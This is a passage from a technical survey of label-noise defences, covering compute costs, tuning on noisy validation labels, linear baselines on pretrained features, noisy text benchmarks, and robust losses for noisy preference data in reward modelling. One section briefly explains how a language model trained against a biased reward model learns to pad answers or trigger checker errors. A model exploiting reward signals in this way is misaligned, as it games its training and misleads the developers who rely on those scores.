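Stored gradients are the exception, because ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters and one gradient per image would fill 4.2 terabytes. TracIn avoids this storage if it immediately takes the dot product of each gradient with the validation gradient and keeps only the result.

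The programming effort also varies. A robust loss changes one line of the training code, and confident learning works on saved predictions, so neither requires other changes to that code. DivideMix replaces the whole training loop. Learning sample weights requires differentiating through a model update, which ordinary training code rarely does.

### Checked labels and review

Paying people to check labels can easily cost more than the computing. At 30 seconds per label, one person needs about eight hours to check a trusted set of 1,000 images. If three people check every image, the total is 25 hours of work.

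Mislabelled images take longer to review than correctly labelled ones. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) simulates a review in which annotators keep adding labels to an image until one class leads. A correct label needs one person to confirm it, but a wrong label needs at least two new labels, because the first only produces a tie. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 images, of which 8,000 are mislabelled. Reviewing them takes at least 18,000 new labels, or 150 hours at 30 seconds per label, and longer if some of the images are ambiguous.

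Bernhardt and colleagues reduce the work by reviewing clear mistakes first. They score each image by the cross-entropy of its recorded label minus the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's prediction. If the model assigns 5% probability to the recorded label and 95% to another class, the score is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. If the probabilities are 40% and 60%, the score is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.24. Compared with random checking in their simulations, ranking by this score needed a third as many new labels to reach 90% correct labels on chest X-rays, and 40% as many on CIFAR-10 images.

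### Tuning on noisy validation data

Nearly every defence has settings, and each combination a team tries requires another training run. Testing three values for the setting of generalised cross-entropy takes three hours. Testing three values each for DivideMix's warm-up length, cut-off and weight on unlabelled examples means 27 combinations, which take 135 hours. Some settings, such as the strength of ELR's penalty, barely affect accuracy, but Co-teaching can lose 20 points if the assumed noise rate is wrong.

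The team also needs a way to compare the results. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) points out that clean validation examples have to come from the test data or from manual checking. It instead uses the same settings in all its experiments. Other researchers tune on noisy labels, as *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) does for two of its settings.

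Comparing two models on noisy validation labels is safe under symmetric noise, which narrows the gap in their measured accuracy but keeps their order. With ten classes and 40% noise, a ten-point lead in true accuracy shrinks to about 5.6 points, so the comparison needs more validation examples.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a perfect classifier gets the highest possible accuracy on noisy data if the noise depends only on the class and each class's correct label is more common than any one wrong label. They also show that, with 99% probability, accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy validation examples overstates a model's accuracy on the noisy distribution by at most 4.8 points. They consider this enough for choosing a model. But at 40% symmetric noise, 4.8 points on noisy labels correspond to 8.6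 points of true accuracy, and the settings a team compares often differ by less.

The theorem also does not guarantee that validation on noisy labels will rank imperfect models correctly. In the invented cat, dog and truck matrix from the first section, 55% of cats are labelled "cat" and 43% are labelled "dog". A model that calls 30% of cats dogs has a true error of 10%, but scores only 1.2 points below a perfect model on noisy labels. A model that calls 6% of trucks cats has a true error of only 2% but scores 1.8 points below, so validation on noisy labels would favour the first model.

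Systematic label errors can make a perfect model score below an imperfect one. The table compares two spam filters under two kinds of label noise, each at a rate of 8%. The last column uses the newsletter example, in which annotators mark 80% of legitimate newsletters as spam.

| Filter | True accuracy | Score with random errors | Score with newsletter errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies every email correctly | 100% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
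| Blocks all newsletters, otherwise correct | 90% | 83.6% | 98.0% |

More validation data would only make the team more confident in the wrong filter. Tuning would also favour settings that weaken the defence, such as a less robust loss or a later stopping point, because they help the model learn the annotators' mistake.

Noisy validation labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Bernhardt and colleagues observed this with 40% instance-dependent noise in both the training and validation labels. On the noisy validation set, a classifier pretrained without labels scored 46.5% and one trained with Co-teaching scored 45.9%. On clean labels, the Co-teaching model was more accurate, at 69.9% compared with 65.8%. The 0.6-point gap on the noisy set could be partly chance, but under symmetric noise at the same rate, the Co-teaching model should have led by about 2.3 points.

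Tuning on noisy validation labels is still often better than not tuning. *crowd-hpo* (2025) reports large gains over default settings when tuning on clean labels, and strong improvements when using noisy labels from several annotators with selection rules designed for the noise. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) also found that most methods did better when clean validation labels guided both tuning and early stopping.

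Checked labels help less in tuning detectors' own settings. Pickler and colleagues trained for twice as long as usual, saved the predictions from every pass, and used a small checked sample to choose which passes to average. On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, checking 5% of the training images reduced the share of errors that their best detector missed from 12.6% to 11.4%. Tuning on too small a sample can make detection worse. On a dataset of about 5,900 mushrooms, tuning on 1% of the examples raised the share of missed errors from 0.2% to 12.4%.

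### Large language models

Extra training time and tuning are bigger problems for large models. Suppose pretraining takes 30 days on all the computers a company has. Five-fold confident learning would add 120 days, and learning example weights would lengthen the original run to about 90 days. Tuning is just as hard, because a team that can do only one full run has to choose the settings on smaller models and hope they work on the large one.

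Even methods that avoid retraining can take a lot of compute when applied to pretraining. In the image example, training makes 100 passes over the data, so computing every gradient once takes 1% of the training time. Pretraining often goes through most of its data only once, so computing a gradient for every example takes about as much compute as the whole run. Computing features with the same model takes about a third as much. In-Run Data Shapley avoids a separate pass by using the gradients that training already computes, but it also needs gradients for validation examples.

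Filtering the data with a smaller model before the main run takes less computation. A model with 1% of the parameters needs roughly 1% of the computation per pass, but the labels it flags may not be the ones that harm the larger model. Changing the loss or skipping high-loss examples within a batch requires no extra run.

Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples takes far less computation, and memory is then often the main limit. With a common setup, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 112 GB for the parameters, gradients and optimiser, and a second network would double that. Storing one gradient per example would take 700 terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces this to 1.6 GB but makes the scores less exact. Checking a long answer may also take a reviewer ten minutes instead of 30 seconds. At that rate, reading 10,000 flagged answers once takes about 1,700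 hours.

### Costs for the one-hour job

The times in this table exclude tuning and human review. "Scaled" figures come from a published timing or slowdown, and "calculated" figures follow from the assumptions above.

| Defence | Total time | Basis | Checked labels | Main settings | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 1 hour | Calculated | None | Usually one or two | One changed formula |
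| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 2 hours | Calculated | None | Choice of anchor points | A first network |
| Co-teaching | 2 hours | Calculated | None | Noise rate, speed of dropping | Second network in memory |
| DivideMix | 5 hours | Scaled | None | Warm-up, cut-off, weight on unlabelled examples | Second network, new training loop |
| Averaged logit margin | 2 hours | Calculated | None | Share to flag | Saved predictions |
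| Confident learning, five-fold | 5 hours | Calculated | None | Number of folds | Five extra models |
| Learned weights | 3 hours | Scaled | Trusted set | Trusted batch size, step size | Second-order gradients, more memory |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley, soft | Just over 1 hour | Scaled | Validation set | Number of neighbours, share to remove | 410 MB of features |
| Influence functions | 3 hours | Calculated | Validation set | Hessian approximation, share to remove | A gradient for every example |
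| Data-OOB | 42 days | Calculated | None | Number of models, share to remove | 1,000 extra models |
| Sampled Shapley with retraining | 2 to 860 years | Calculated | Validation set | Number of orders, stopping rule | Up to 15 million extra models |

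## Specialised methods compared with simple baselines

A defence is worth the extra computing time only if it beats simpler ways of training on the same data. Researchers usually compare new defences with each other and with an ordinary network that has memorised the wrong labels, which is easy to beat. The advantage of new defences is often much smaller against stronger baselines.

### A linear classifier on pretrained features

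Zhu and colleagues, who proved that noise-ignorant training is nearly optimal in the worst case, also tried it on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They extracted features from each image with DINOv2, a vision model that Meta had trained on about 142 million unlabelled images. They then trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, on these features, treating every noisy label as correct. They chose the strength of the L2 penalty and the number of optimisation steps by cross-validation on the noisy labels, so the method needed no clean labels.

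The table compares its test accuracy with that of two specialised methods that train their networks from scratch, taken from the public leaderboard for these datasets. ProMix, a filtering method related to DivideMix, was the best specialised method in the comparison. The last three rows use the same linear classifier with other features.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
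|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear, features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 89.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| Linear, features from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images without labels | 91.8% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear, raw pixels | 40.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |

With DINOv2, the linear classifier beats ProMix by one point on the majority-vote labels and by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N. On the worst labels, it trails ProMix by 0.6 points.

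### How much the features contribute

Most of this lead comes from DINOv2. With either ResNet-50, the linear classifier does worse than DivideMix on all three sets of labels. The ImageNet features are so limited that the classifier reaches only 71.8% on CIFAR-100 even with the official labels, about what DivideMix reaches with 40% of the labels wrong. The ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images gives the fairest comparison because it uses no outside data, and there DivideMix leads by 3 to 13 points.

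A linear classifier also loses little accuracy when label errors are random, because it cannot easily memorise thousands of individual errors. When symmetric noise made 70% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.8% with DINOv2 features and from 90.2% to 85.0% with the ImageNet features.

Pretraining no longer protects the model if the whole network trains on the noisy labels, because the labels can then change the features substantially. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on a smaller version of DINOv2, then fine-tuned all the parameters. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. With the worst human labels, it lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 67.4%, far below what DivideMix achieves when trained from scratch.

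To find out whether specialised training still helps once the features are good, the paper's appendix applies four robust methods to the same DINOv2 features:

| Training of the linear classifier | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Absolute error | 99.0% | 95.6% | 82.6% |
| Sigmoid loss | 98.9% | 96.7% | 82.0% |
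| ELR | 98.5% | 95.6% | 82.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.7% | 95.5% | 82.9% |

The sigmoid loss is another robust loss, and sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters at which small changes barely raise the loss. On the worst labels, the sigmoid loss makes about a fifth fewer errors than cross-entropy and is slightly more accurate than ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, none of the four methods improves on cross-entropy. Improvement was possible, since the same classifier reaches 92.9% with clean labels.

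The choice of loss changes the accuracy of these linear classifiers by about one percentage point, while the choice of features changes it by ten or more. The experiment does not include ProMix or DivideMix with DINOv2 features, and methods like these, which filter or relabel examples, might gain more from those features than a robust loss does.

### Training on the clean validation examples

The DINOv2 experiment used no clean labels for training. In text classification, many specialised methods use some cleanly labelled examples, but only as a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examines whether those examples would be more useful as training data.

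The paper studies weak supervision, in which labels come from cheap sources, such as a rule that marks every film review containing "awful" as negative. Many of the label errors are therefore systematic. Across eight datasets, the paper compares five ways of training on such labels, including the reweighting algorithm of Ren and colleagues.

These methods depended heavily on their clean validation examples to succeed. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the clean examples alone, about ten per class were often enough to match or beat the specialised methods. For a task with four classes, that is about 40 labels, or 20 minutes of work at 30 seconds per label. With fewer than five clean examples per class, the best specialised method still performed better.

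The paper also tests a two-stage baseline that trains the model first on all the weak labels, as if they were correct, and then on the few clean ones. Once every method could train on the clean examples in this way, the more elaborate methods had almost no advantage left. So few clean examples are probably enough because the pretrained model already represents the meaning of the text and only has to learn which label goes with it.

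Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the usual datasets are too easy to show the value of weak supervision. They reproduced the earlier paper's result on those datasets, then built harder tasks, some with many more classes and some that require expert knowledge, and wrote the labelling rules more carefully. On the tasks with many classes, training on clean labels took more than 1,000 labels to match weak supervision. On a legal task, it did not match weak supervision with any number of clean labels they tested.

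The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With 100 classes, ten clean examples per class already make 1,000 labels. The legal result is harder to reconcile, and legal labels also cost more because lawyers must provide them. However, the reply mainly shows that a large set of noisy labels can contain more information than a small set of clean ones. This does not mean the noisy labels need a specialised training method, since the two-stage baseline also uses them.

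### Filtering compared with random removal

Filtering changes which examples remain in a dataset and also makes it smaller. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, separated the two effects by also removing the same number of examples at random. They tested two filters by fine-tuning a Russian version of BERT on three text datasets. The first filter was confident learning with four-fold predictions, and the second was dataset cartography, which trains a model for ten epochs and removes the examples whose recorded labels have the lowest average predicted probability.

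The scores are macro F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is.

| Task and number of training examples | Filter | Share removed | No removal | Filtered | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts, 49,123 | Confident learning | 3.8% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| | Dataset cartography | 9.3% | 93.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Acceptability of sentences, 8,524 | Confident learning | 18.4% | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
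| | Dataset cartography | 14.5% | 66.4 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, 2,337 | Confident learning | 35.5% | 64.4 | 65.8 | 52.3 |
| | Dataset cartography | 11.0% | 64.4 | 64.4 | 58.5 |

Only one of the six filtered models beats the model trained on all the data. Shevchenko and Bruches conclude that both filters outperform random removal on every dataset, but on the forum posts confident learning scores 0.05 points below random removal. In the other five comparisons, the filters do better than chance at choosing what to remove. Beating random removal does not make a filter useful, because anyone with noisy data can also train on all of it.

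On the acceptability task, the filters may have removed many correct labels. Most sentences are acceptable, but 82% of the examples that confident learning removed and 94% of those that cartography removed were labelled "unacceptable". Removing so much of the smaller class is likely to lower a score that weights both classes equally. Nobody checked the removed examples by hand, so the share that were mislabelled is unknown.

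The one success is also uncertain. The smallest dataset has only about 290 test examples, so a gain of 1.3 points is roughly four examples. Each result comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs may be large. Removing a random 11% of this dataset lowered the score by six points, which seems too big a drop to come from the lost data alone.

### Human errors in text

If filters and other defences work better when more labels are wrong, the effect should appear in heavily mislabelled text. For *NoisyAG-News*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 60 people label 50,000 news articles as world, sport, business, or science and technology news, with three labels per article. The noise rate is 10% if each article gets the correct label whenever at least one person chose it, about 20% with a majority vote, and 38% if each article gets a wrong label whenever at least one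 person chose one.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on these labels and on synthetic ones. The last column of the table uses random errors with the same transition matrix as the human errors.

| Training method | Human errors, 10% | Human errors, 20% | Human errors, 38% | Random errors, same matrix, 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.6% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 90.2% |
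| Co-teaching | 90.4% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Label smoothing | 90.5% | 86.8% | 77.0% | 90.2% |
| Transition matrix learned in training | 90.1% | 86.7% | 79.5% | 70.0% |
| Transition matrix from prior information | 90.4% | 87.5% | 84.6% | 90.7% |

Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less certain targets, such as 90% instead of 100% for the recorded label. At noise rates of 10% and 20%, none of these methods improves on ordinary fine-tuning by more than 0.6 points. The original comparison makes them look better because its baseline figures match those of BERT, which scored about a point lower than RoBERTa at 20% noise.

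Specialised methods can also perform much worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On the random errors in the last column, Co-teaching scored 12 points lower and the learned transition matrix scored 20 points lower.

When 38% of the labels are human errors, however, prior information about the transition matrix raises accuracy by 7.5 points. The matrix probably helps with articles that receive a particular wrong label more often than the correct one, as it did with Patrini and colleagues' mislabelled trucks. In practice, this information would have to come from a trusted set.

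For *NoisywikiHow*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) imitated human errors instead of collecting them. Their dataset contains 89,143 instructions, such as "Check calories on food packaging", in 158 categories, such as "Losing Weight". To create an error, they replaced an instruction with a very similar one from elsewhere and kept the original label. They then fine-tuned BART, another pretrained language model, with and without defences.

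With the imitated errors, Co-teaching and another method that selects examples by their loss did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at most noise rates, though both clearly beat it when the errors were symmetric. With 40% symmetric noise, wrong labels had visibly higher losses early in training, but with the imitated errors the losses of correct and wrong labels largely overlapped. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports the same problem with degraded inputs. If a wrong label remains plausible for the input, a network fits it as easily as a correct one.

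One defence, SEAL, beat ordinary fine-tuning at every noise rate in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues had designed SEAL for instance-dependent noise. It averages the model's predictions for each example during training, then retrains the model with these averages as the new labels, which takes a lot of extra computing time.

The two text benchmarks gave conflicting results on how harmful such errors are. Huang and colleagues found human errors much worse than symmetric ones, while Wu and colleagues found their imitated errors less harmful. The way they created the errors may explain the difference. In the news data, a model trained on a business article labelled "world" learns a wrong answer for other business articles in the test. In the instruction data, the substituted texts come from material outside the 158 categories, so learning their labels conflicts less with the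 correct answers in the test.

### Conditions that decide the outcome

Whether a specialised method is worth using depends mainly on the features available, the type of error and the number of clean labels.

Specialised methods help most clearly when a network has to learn its features from the noisy data. On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, DivideMix scored about 15 points higher than Wei and colleagues' ResNet-34 with ordinary training. This advantage probably extends to data for which no good pretrained model exists, such as unusual sensor readings. A quick way to check is to train a linear classifier on the best available features, which takes little more time than computing the features once.

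Specialised methods may not help even when the features are poor. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on seven sets of medical images. The methods became much less accurate at high noise rates and on real labelling errors, and sometimes did worse than ordinary training. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, only two of the ten beat ordinary cross-entropy training, and only slightly. Many medical datasets also have rare classes, which makes it harder to select clean examples. Ma and colleagues improved some of the methods by giving each class its own selection threshold.

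High rates of random noise also favour specialised methods such as Co-teaching, as long as the model can memorise its labels. Good fixed features remove this advantage. With half the labels of CIFAR-10 wrong at random, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reaches 99.1% accuracy without any defence. But such features do not protect against every kind of error. When Zhu and colleagues used synthetic instance-dependent noise instead, the same classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% at 30% noise to 74.7% at 50%.

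Clean labels can make a specialised method unnecessary. Fine-tuning a good pretrained model on about ten clean labels per class is often enough, although tasks with many classes or difficult expert judgments may need far more. With fewer than five per class, a method that makes better use of the noisy labels can still outperform fine-tuning on the clean ones.

A strong language model can now supply many of the labels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or an institution. They used current language models to relabel SemCor, the standard training collection for this task, and retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing their design. The systems gained several F1 points on test sets that the relabelling had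 not touched. The study did not compare relabelling with noise-robust training, so it does not show which is better. Relabelling also depends on the labelling model's accuracy. The best models choose the right meaning about 95% of the time on this task, but a less accurate model can pass on its mistakes, as BiomedCLIP did with the tissue images.

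## Wrong labels from human preferences and weaker models

Much of the training that turns a language model into an assistant uses comparisons as labels. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers then usually train a reward model, which scores answers, and adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. If two answers have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, a rater prefers A with probability

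*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

An answer that leads by two points therefore has an 88% chance of being chosen. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since preference training began. In both cases, a wrong label is a flipped pair, where the recorded winner is the worse answer.

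### Why raters' errors follow a pattern

Raters often cannot check whether a long answer is correct, so they may judge it by its length, how confident it sounds, or whether it flatters them. These cues appear across all kinds of prompts, so a reward model can learn them as signs of quality. Language models used as judges have similar biases. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that these models often favour long answers that contain factual errors.

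Length can also cause labelling errors when raters have no bias towards long answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, point out that long answers take more effort to compare. This makes raters less reliable whichever answer is better, whereas a bias towards length produces wrong labels only when the shorter answer is better.

Training against the reward model then amplifies its systematic errors. If padding raises the score, the language model learns to pad, whereas scattered wrong labels give it no pattern to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that the same holds for automatic checkers. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can make training collapse.

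### The robust preference loss

The order of the two answers is arbitrary, so random flips have the same rate *e* in both directions. Backward correction then takes a simple form, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed for DPO in 2024:

*L*<sub>robust</sub> = ((1 − *e*) · *L* − *e* · *L*<sub>flipped</sub>) / (1 − 2*e*)

*L* is the ordinary loss for the recorded choice and *L*<sub>flipped</sub> is the loss for the opposite choice. At *e* = 0.1, the formula becomes 1.125*L* − 0.125*L*<sub>flipped</sub>. If the model gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning, the correction changes the loss from 0.22 to 0.05 for a correct label and from 1.61 to 1.78 for a flipped one. As with any backward correction, the corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean label.

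The formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of being flipped, that this chance is below one half, and that the developer knows it. A bias towards longer answers violates the first assumption. Suppose one pair in eight compares a padded answer with a better short one, and raters choose the padded answer in 80% of these pairs but make no other mistakes. The overall noise rate is 10%, so a developer might well set *e* to 0.1. Ordinary training would teach the reward model that padded answers win 80% of these comparisons. The robust loss raises this to (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 87.5%, because it treats the minority labels, which are correct here, as the likely mistakes.

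It also mishandles the other pairs, whose labels are all correct. Like other backward-corrected forms of cross-entropy, it has no lower limit, so it keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues replace the single rate with an estimate for each pair. Their flip-aware loss is

−log((1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*))

where *e* now varies from pair to pair. This is forward correction with a separate matrix for each example. The table shows how strongly four losses push the model towards the recorded choice, with *e* = 0.1 throughout, which gives label smoothing a target of 90%.

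| Model's probability *p* for the recorded choice | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Robust | Flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The robust loss adds 0.125 to every push, even for a choice that already looks certain. The flip-aware loss gives almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model. If the estimated flip rate for a pair is 50%, the push is zero. Above 50% it reverses, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded choice.

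A logistic regression estimates the flip rate from the lengths of the two answers and the probabilities and scores the language model assigns them. The language model first trains the regression during a warm-up, and then training alternates between the two. Without the warm-up, accuracy on one dataset fell from 98.6% to 85.0%.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped pairs that a randomly generated logistic model marked as likely errors. They then measured how often the trained model ranked unaltered test pairs correctly. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of judgements by a language model:

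| Flips added to the training data | DPO | Robust loss | Flip-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of the pairs flipped, the robust loss did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing. The flip-aware loss also helped larger models. With it, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% at the same noise rate, compared with 66.6% for the best other method.

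These gains probably overstate how much the method would help with real preferences. The artificial flips came from a model of the same form as the one that estimates them, although Xu and colleagues made the task harder by limiting the estimator to lengths. Without added flips, the method ranked test pairs better, but its written answers did not improve. Its answers beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

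The choice of features is also a problem when raters are biased. The regression uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that raters are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that they favour the longer answer, since that would require a high flip rate when the shorter answer is better and a low one when the longer answer is better.

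### Leaving out labels that contradict similar answers

Pan and colleagues avoid assuming a single flip rate by discarding suspect labels. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on single answers labelled good or bad. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total penalty is as small as possible. Here it matches the answers with their recorded labels to the same answers with the model's predictions. The penalty for a match is high if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree.

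SelectiveRM matches only part of the data and trains on that part, whereas a full matching would have to include every label. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, for example, it matches 80% of the data. Suppose nine of ten similar answers are labelled good and one is labelled bad, but the model predicts that all ten are good. The bad label has no close match among the predictions, so the method tends to leave it out.

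The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and trained a small network on features from an existing reward model. SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so earlier defences achieved most of the same improvement. A version of SelectiveRM that ignored the similarity between texts did nearly as well as the full method, at 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

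When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. But the experiments don't test the kind of noise that motivated the method, because the flip rates depended at most on the label's class and not on the text. If raters generally overrate padded answers, similar padded answers will share the wrong label and match one another closely. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail on noise that resembles clean patterns.

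### The estimate that 39% of a dataset is noisy

To show how common wrong preferences are, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
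| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The flags depend on a model's predictions, but Pan and colleagues do not report which model they used or how they turned comparisons into labels for single answers. They also do not report checking the flagged examples by hand. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 comparisons, so the 321,600 examples are probably the individual answers, each labelled by whether the rater chose it.

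If so, many flags would appear even in a perfect dataset. Suppose each comparison pairs two random answers and the rater always picks the better one. An answer that is better than 80% of the others has an 80% chance of being chosen. A model that measures the quality of each answer perfectly, but is given only one at a time, should predict "chosen" for every answer above the median. Its predictions would contradict 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct, because good answers sometimes lose to even better ones. Confident learning ignores the less certain cases, but it would still estimate that a sixth of the labels are wrong.

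A less capable model would produce a higher estimate. If its predictions were unrelated to the labels, the estimate would be about 50%, close to the figure for SHP. The 39% could therefore come from wrong choices, the conversion to single answers or poor predictions, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

Even if a good model compared both answers, its disagreement with a label would not prove the label wrong. One rater may want a short answer and another a thorough one, and neither choice is an error unless the instructions say which to prefer. A low rate of flagged labels does not prove that the labels are right either. Cleanlab would not flag the systematic errors of the language model that labelled UltraFeedback, because another model can easily predict them. Pan and colleagues nevertheless take the low rates as evidence that three of the datasets are clean enough to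 test on. Asking several people to rejudge a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs under written criteria would give a better estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Shifted ratings and random ratings

Some datasets also record how much better one answer is than the other. In HelpSteer2, these ratings run from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict the ratings by learning cut-offs on the difference between the two answers' scores. A small difference might mean "slightly better" and a larger one "much better".

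They corrupted the training ratings in two ways. The first, which they call systematic shift noise, moved a rating one step up or down with equal probability. The second replaced a rating with a random one from the whole scale. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models on which guessing gives 50%.

| Share of ratings corrupted | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
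|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating up or down by one step did no visible harm, because a single step can create or break a tie but cannot reverse a preference. For example, a rating of 1 becomes 0 or 2. The steps up and down also largely cancel out, except at the ends of the scale. Replacing a rating at random reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing half the ratings reverses about 21% of clear preferences.

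Despite its name, the shift is not a systematic error, because nothing about the answers predicts its direction. Some consistent errors would be equally harmless. If raters exaggerated every preference, turning 1 into 2 and −1 into −2, the order would stay the same and the learned cut-offs could adjust. But if raters moved every rating two steps towards the longer answer, a slight preference for the shorter one would become a slight preference for the longer one. The cut-offs could not correct this error, because its direction depends on which answer is longer, and the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores.

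### Noise that depends on what raters compare

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested noise of this kind on simulated robots, where the true reward is known. A program chose the movement clip with the higher reward from each pair, and the researchers flipped some of its choices. They used RIME, a leading method for noisy preferences. RIME follows the small-loss rule, so it keeps choices that match the reward model's predictions and reverses those that differ most from them.

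The table gives the robots' average final reward with 30% of the choices flipped. Higher is better, and results often varied by more than 100 points between runs.

| Which choices were flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those between similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those the reward model found closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mix of both criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

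On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, feature-dependent flips did more damage than random ones. When the reward model gives both options about equal probability, either label has a loss of about 0.69, so filtering by loss cannot separate flipped labels from correct ones. On Walker, however, several kinds of feature-dependent noise were easier to handle than random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing two similar movements often matters little because their rewards are similar.

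RIME was also compared with three methods that have no defence against noise. It failed to come first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. An average method among four would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against RIME. That result does show that a defence designed for random flips can do worse than no defence at all.

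A vision-language model's labelling errors did less harm than random errors in a simple task. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, compare images of a cart balancing a pole. It chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, but mostly between similar images. A controller trained on its choices scored −201, where zero is best, while one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate scored −2,237.

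### Errors that a stronger model can imitate

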